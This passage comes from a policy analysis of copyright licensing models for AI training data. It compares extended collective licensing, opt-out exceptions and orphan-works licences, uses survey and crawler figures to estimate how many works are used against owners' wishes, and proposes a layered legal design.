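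| Orphan works licence | 20% | 80,000 | A public authority, for owners nobody can find | They can claim the fee if they come forward, but may have to wait for the licence to end |
| Out-of-commerce licence | None for commercial training | None | A representative CMO, for a library's old works | They can exclude their works at any time |
| ECL | 54% | 180,000 | A representative CMO, for every owner of that kind of work | They can exclude their works and claim equal pay, if they hear of the licence |
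| Statutory licence | 100% | 400,000 | The legislature, for everyone | They cannot refuse, and payment depends on registration or on someone finding them |

The zero for opt-in rests on the assumption that the person who signs the licence is also the person who cares whether the work is used for training. When a publisher signs for a novelist who objects, the table counts her book as willingly licensed.

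### Measured rates

The example assumes that effective objections remove 10% of all works, but in Lawenda's random sample of Slovak websites, 4.30% objected to training. If owners of 40% of works object, as in the example, that rate means only about one objection in nine is expressed in a machine-readable signal. The exception would then cover 957,000 works, 357,000 of them (37%) against their owners' wishes. Some crawlers also disregard the signal. Kim and colleagues found that crawlers collecting AI training data obeyed a full ban in 77% of their requests.

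But a website is not a work, and the 4.30% gives only the product of *d* and *e*. If 4.30% of owners object and all of them manage to say so, the developer overrides nobody's objection. Liu and colleagues measured the two numbers separately in a survey of artists. About 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, and 11 of the 203 used robots.txt, about one in eighteen of those who wanted to block. In a corpus of such artists' work, nearly every work would be included against its owner's wishes. Nobody has asked ordinary website owners the same questions.

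Fewer writers seem to object. The Bookseller reports that 81% of those in the ALCS survey would support a licence if the society secured one. If the other 19% all object, and a quarter of objections take effect, about 15% of works are used against their writers' wishes. If only half of them object, the share is about 7%. Support was lower on another question in the same survey, so the true share could be higher. In the same survey, 72% would expect to be able to opt out of any licensing scheme, so a statutory licence would disappoint many writers who are willing to be paid for training.

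Software platforms can quickly raise the number of objections without necessarily making them a better reflection of what owners want. Lawenda found that 60% to 95% of a platform's sites had settings against training when the platform switched them on by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to do it. Suppose such defaults blocked 600,000 of the million works, regardless of what the owners wanted, and nobody changed the setting. This would protect 240,000 works whose owners object, more than twice as many as in the original example, but it would also withhold 360,000 works whose owners don't mind. Of the 400,000 works left, 40% would still belong to people who object.

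Owners can change a default that doesn't suit them, but few do. On Shoptet, an online shop platform that preselects a refusal of training, only about 1% of shops permit all uses. Advice from an organisation that owners trust may better distinguish those willing to allow training from those who are not. The Danish music society Koda and the Danish publishers' association have recommended that their members reserve their rights, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

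The best figure for exclusions from an extended licence comes from Norway's online bookshelf. When it held 135,000 works, owners had removed 3,500, or about 2.5%, according to an AFP report in Dawn. At that rate, ECL would leave 585,000 of the example's 600,000 works. Most of the removed titles were school and children's books, which are very profitable for publishers, so a developer would probably lose the most commercially valuable works first. The Norwegian figure also covers only reading on a website, and owners may feel more strongly about AI training.

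The assumption that half the members' works are opted in looks very optimistic for now. More than 250 British publishers have joined the collective AI scheme, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. That is at most 6% of the more than 4,500 publishers PLS represents, and the true share may be lower because the scheme also accepts publishers who are not PLS members. If 6% of the members' works in the example were licensed, the developer would get 18,000 works instead of 150,000. Publishers differ so much in size that a few large ones could change that number considerably.

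The share of non-members who would claim their money depends mostly on how much they are owed. A typical American class action receives about 10% of possible claims, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, but claims in the Anthropic settlement covered 91.3% of the books. At 10%, ECL would pay the owners of 297,000 of the 540,000 works, and at 91.3% it would pay for about 517,000. With fees of about a euro per work, the rate would probably be much closer to 10%. Even the Anthropic rate applies only to registered books, and the claims covered only about 6% of the roughly seven million pirated works that Writer Beware counts.

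The share of owners nobody can find varies just as widely. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the administrator in the same settlement reached someone for nearly every book, using contact details from more than 170 publishers, the US Copyright Office and a commercial database of book numbers. Owners of older library books are much harder to find. In *Seeking New Landscapes*, Stratton (2011) tried to clear the rights in 140 British Library books, ten from each decade between 1870 and 2010. Of those that were or might be in copyright, 43% were orphan works.

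Age was not the only cause, since half of the 1980s books that were definitely in copyright were orphans. Self-published books made up 51% of the orphans, and most people on the web publish their own work, so the example's 20% may be too low for a web corpus.

Half an hour per search is too low, judging by the British Library's experience. Stratton's searches took an average of four hours a book, including requests for permission, so 200,000 orphan works would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 years of one person's work. An automated system called ARROW, which linked library catalogues with rights databases, took less than five minutes a title, which would cut the total to at most about 17,000 hours. ARROW reached the same clearance result as the manual search in 92% of cases, so its result would differ for about 16,000 of the 200,000 works. A manual search could have found the owners of some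 of those.

Stratton also sought permission to digitise books and put them online. Rightholders granted it for 17% of the books and did not grant it for 26%. For another 26% nobody replied, and for 31% she found no contact details. Rightholders therefore agreed for about 40% of the books that got an answer. Only about a hundred books were involved, and the request was not for AI training, so the figures are weak evidence of how often rightholders would consent to it.

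The assumption that a representative CMO exists for 60% of the works has the least evidence. It might hold for a corpus of books, newspapers and songs. If the corpus came mostly from blogs and forums and the share were 10%, ECL would cover only 90,000 works.

### A layered design

A legislator does not have to choose one structure for everything. It could assign each kind of work to the structure that suits its owners:

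| Kind of work | Structure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large news archives, record catalogues and picture agencies | Direct opt-in licence | Each deal covers many works, and the owners already sell training rights |
| Books, articles and songs in fields with a representative CMO | ECL, with several months' notice before training | The CMO can negotiate, write to the non-members it can trace and hold money for the rest |
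| Blogs, forum posts and amateur photographs | Opt-out exception | No CMO can speak for the owners, and asking each one costs too much |
| Unpublished letters and diaries | Individual permission, or a public authority's licence after a search | CMOs generally do not represent these authors, as Stratton points out, and the contents may be private |

A single objection would take a work out of both the extended licence and the exception. Developers would not have to search for the owners of orphan works in the second and third groups.

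Take the million works again. The opt-in licences cover 150,000, and the extended licence applies to the other 450,000 for which a representative CMO exists. The exception applies to the remaining 400,000. (The example has no unpublished letters.) Suppose the notice makes half of the objections effective under the extended licence, while the exception stays at a quarter:

| Layer | Usable works | Used against the owner's wish |
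|---|---|---|
| Opt-in licences | 150,000 | 0 |
| ECL | 330,000 | 120,000 |
| Opt-out exception | 360,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 840,000 | 240,000 (29%) |

Under the exception alone, 900,000 works were usable, 300,000 of them against their owners' wishes. The layered design makes 60,000 fewer works usable, all because the notice helped their owners refuse. It also pays the owners of 288,000 works, if one non-member in five claims. But most of the bloggers and forum users who object are no better off. A levy of the kind Open Future proposes could bring them some money, though not a way to refuse.

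Norway already separates uses in a similar way. Kopinor's agreement for training language models covers newspaper content more than a year old, while its agreement for the online bookshelf does not allow AI training on the books.

In the EU, this design would need a change in the law, because Article 4 already lets developers train on unreserved books and articles without paying. Lawmakers could switch off that exception for a kind of work once a representative CMO offers a licence for it. The rules on out-of-commerce works already take this approach, since libraries may rely on the exception for those works only where no such CMO exists. The Article 4 exception should lapse only while a licence is available on reasonable terms, to avoid the problem faced by the Swedish library whose CMO would not offer one. Otherwise, a CMO could block training on a whole field by refusing to negotiate.

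The borders between the layers would cause disputes. A newspaper article copied onto a blog is still a newspaper article, but a developer whose crawler finds it among blog posts saves money by treating it as one. Fingerprints in a registry could identify many such copies. The borders would also move. If bloggers formed a society with enough support to be representative, their posts could pass from the exception to an extended licence, and developers would then pay for them.
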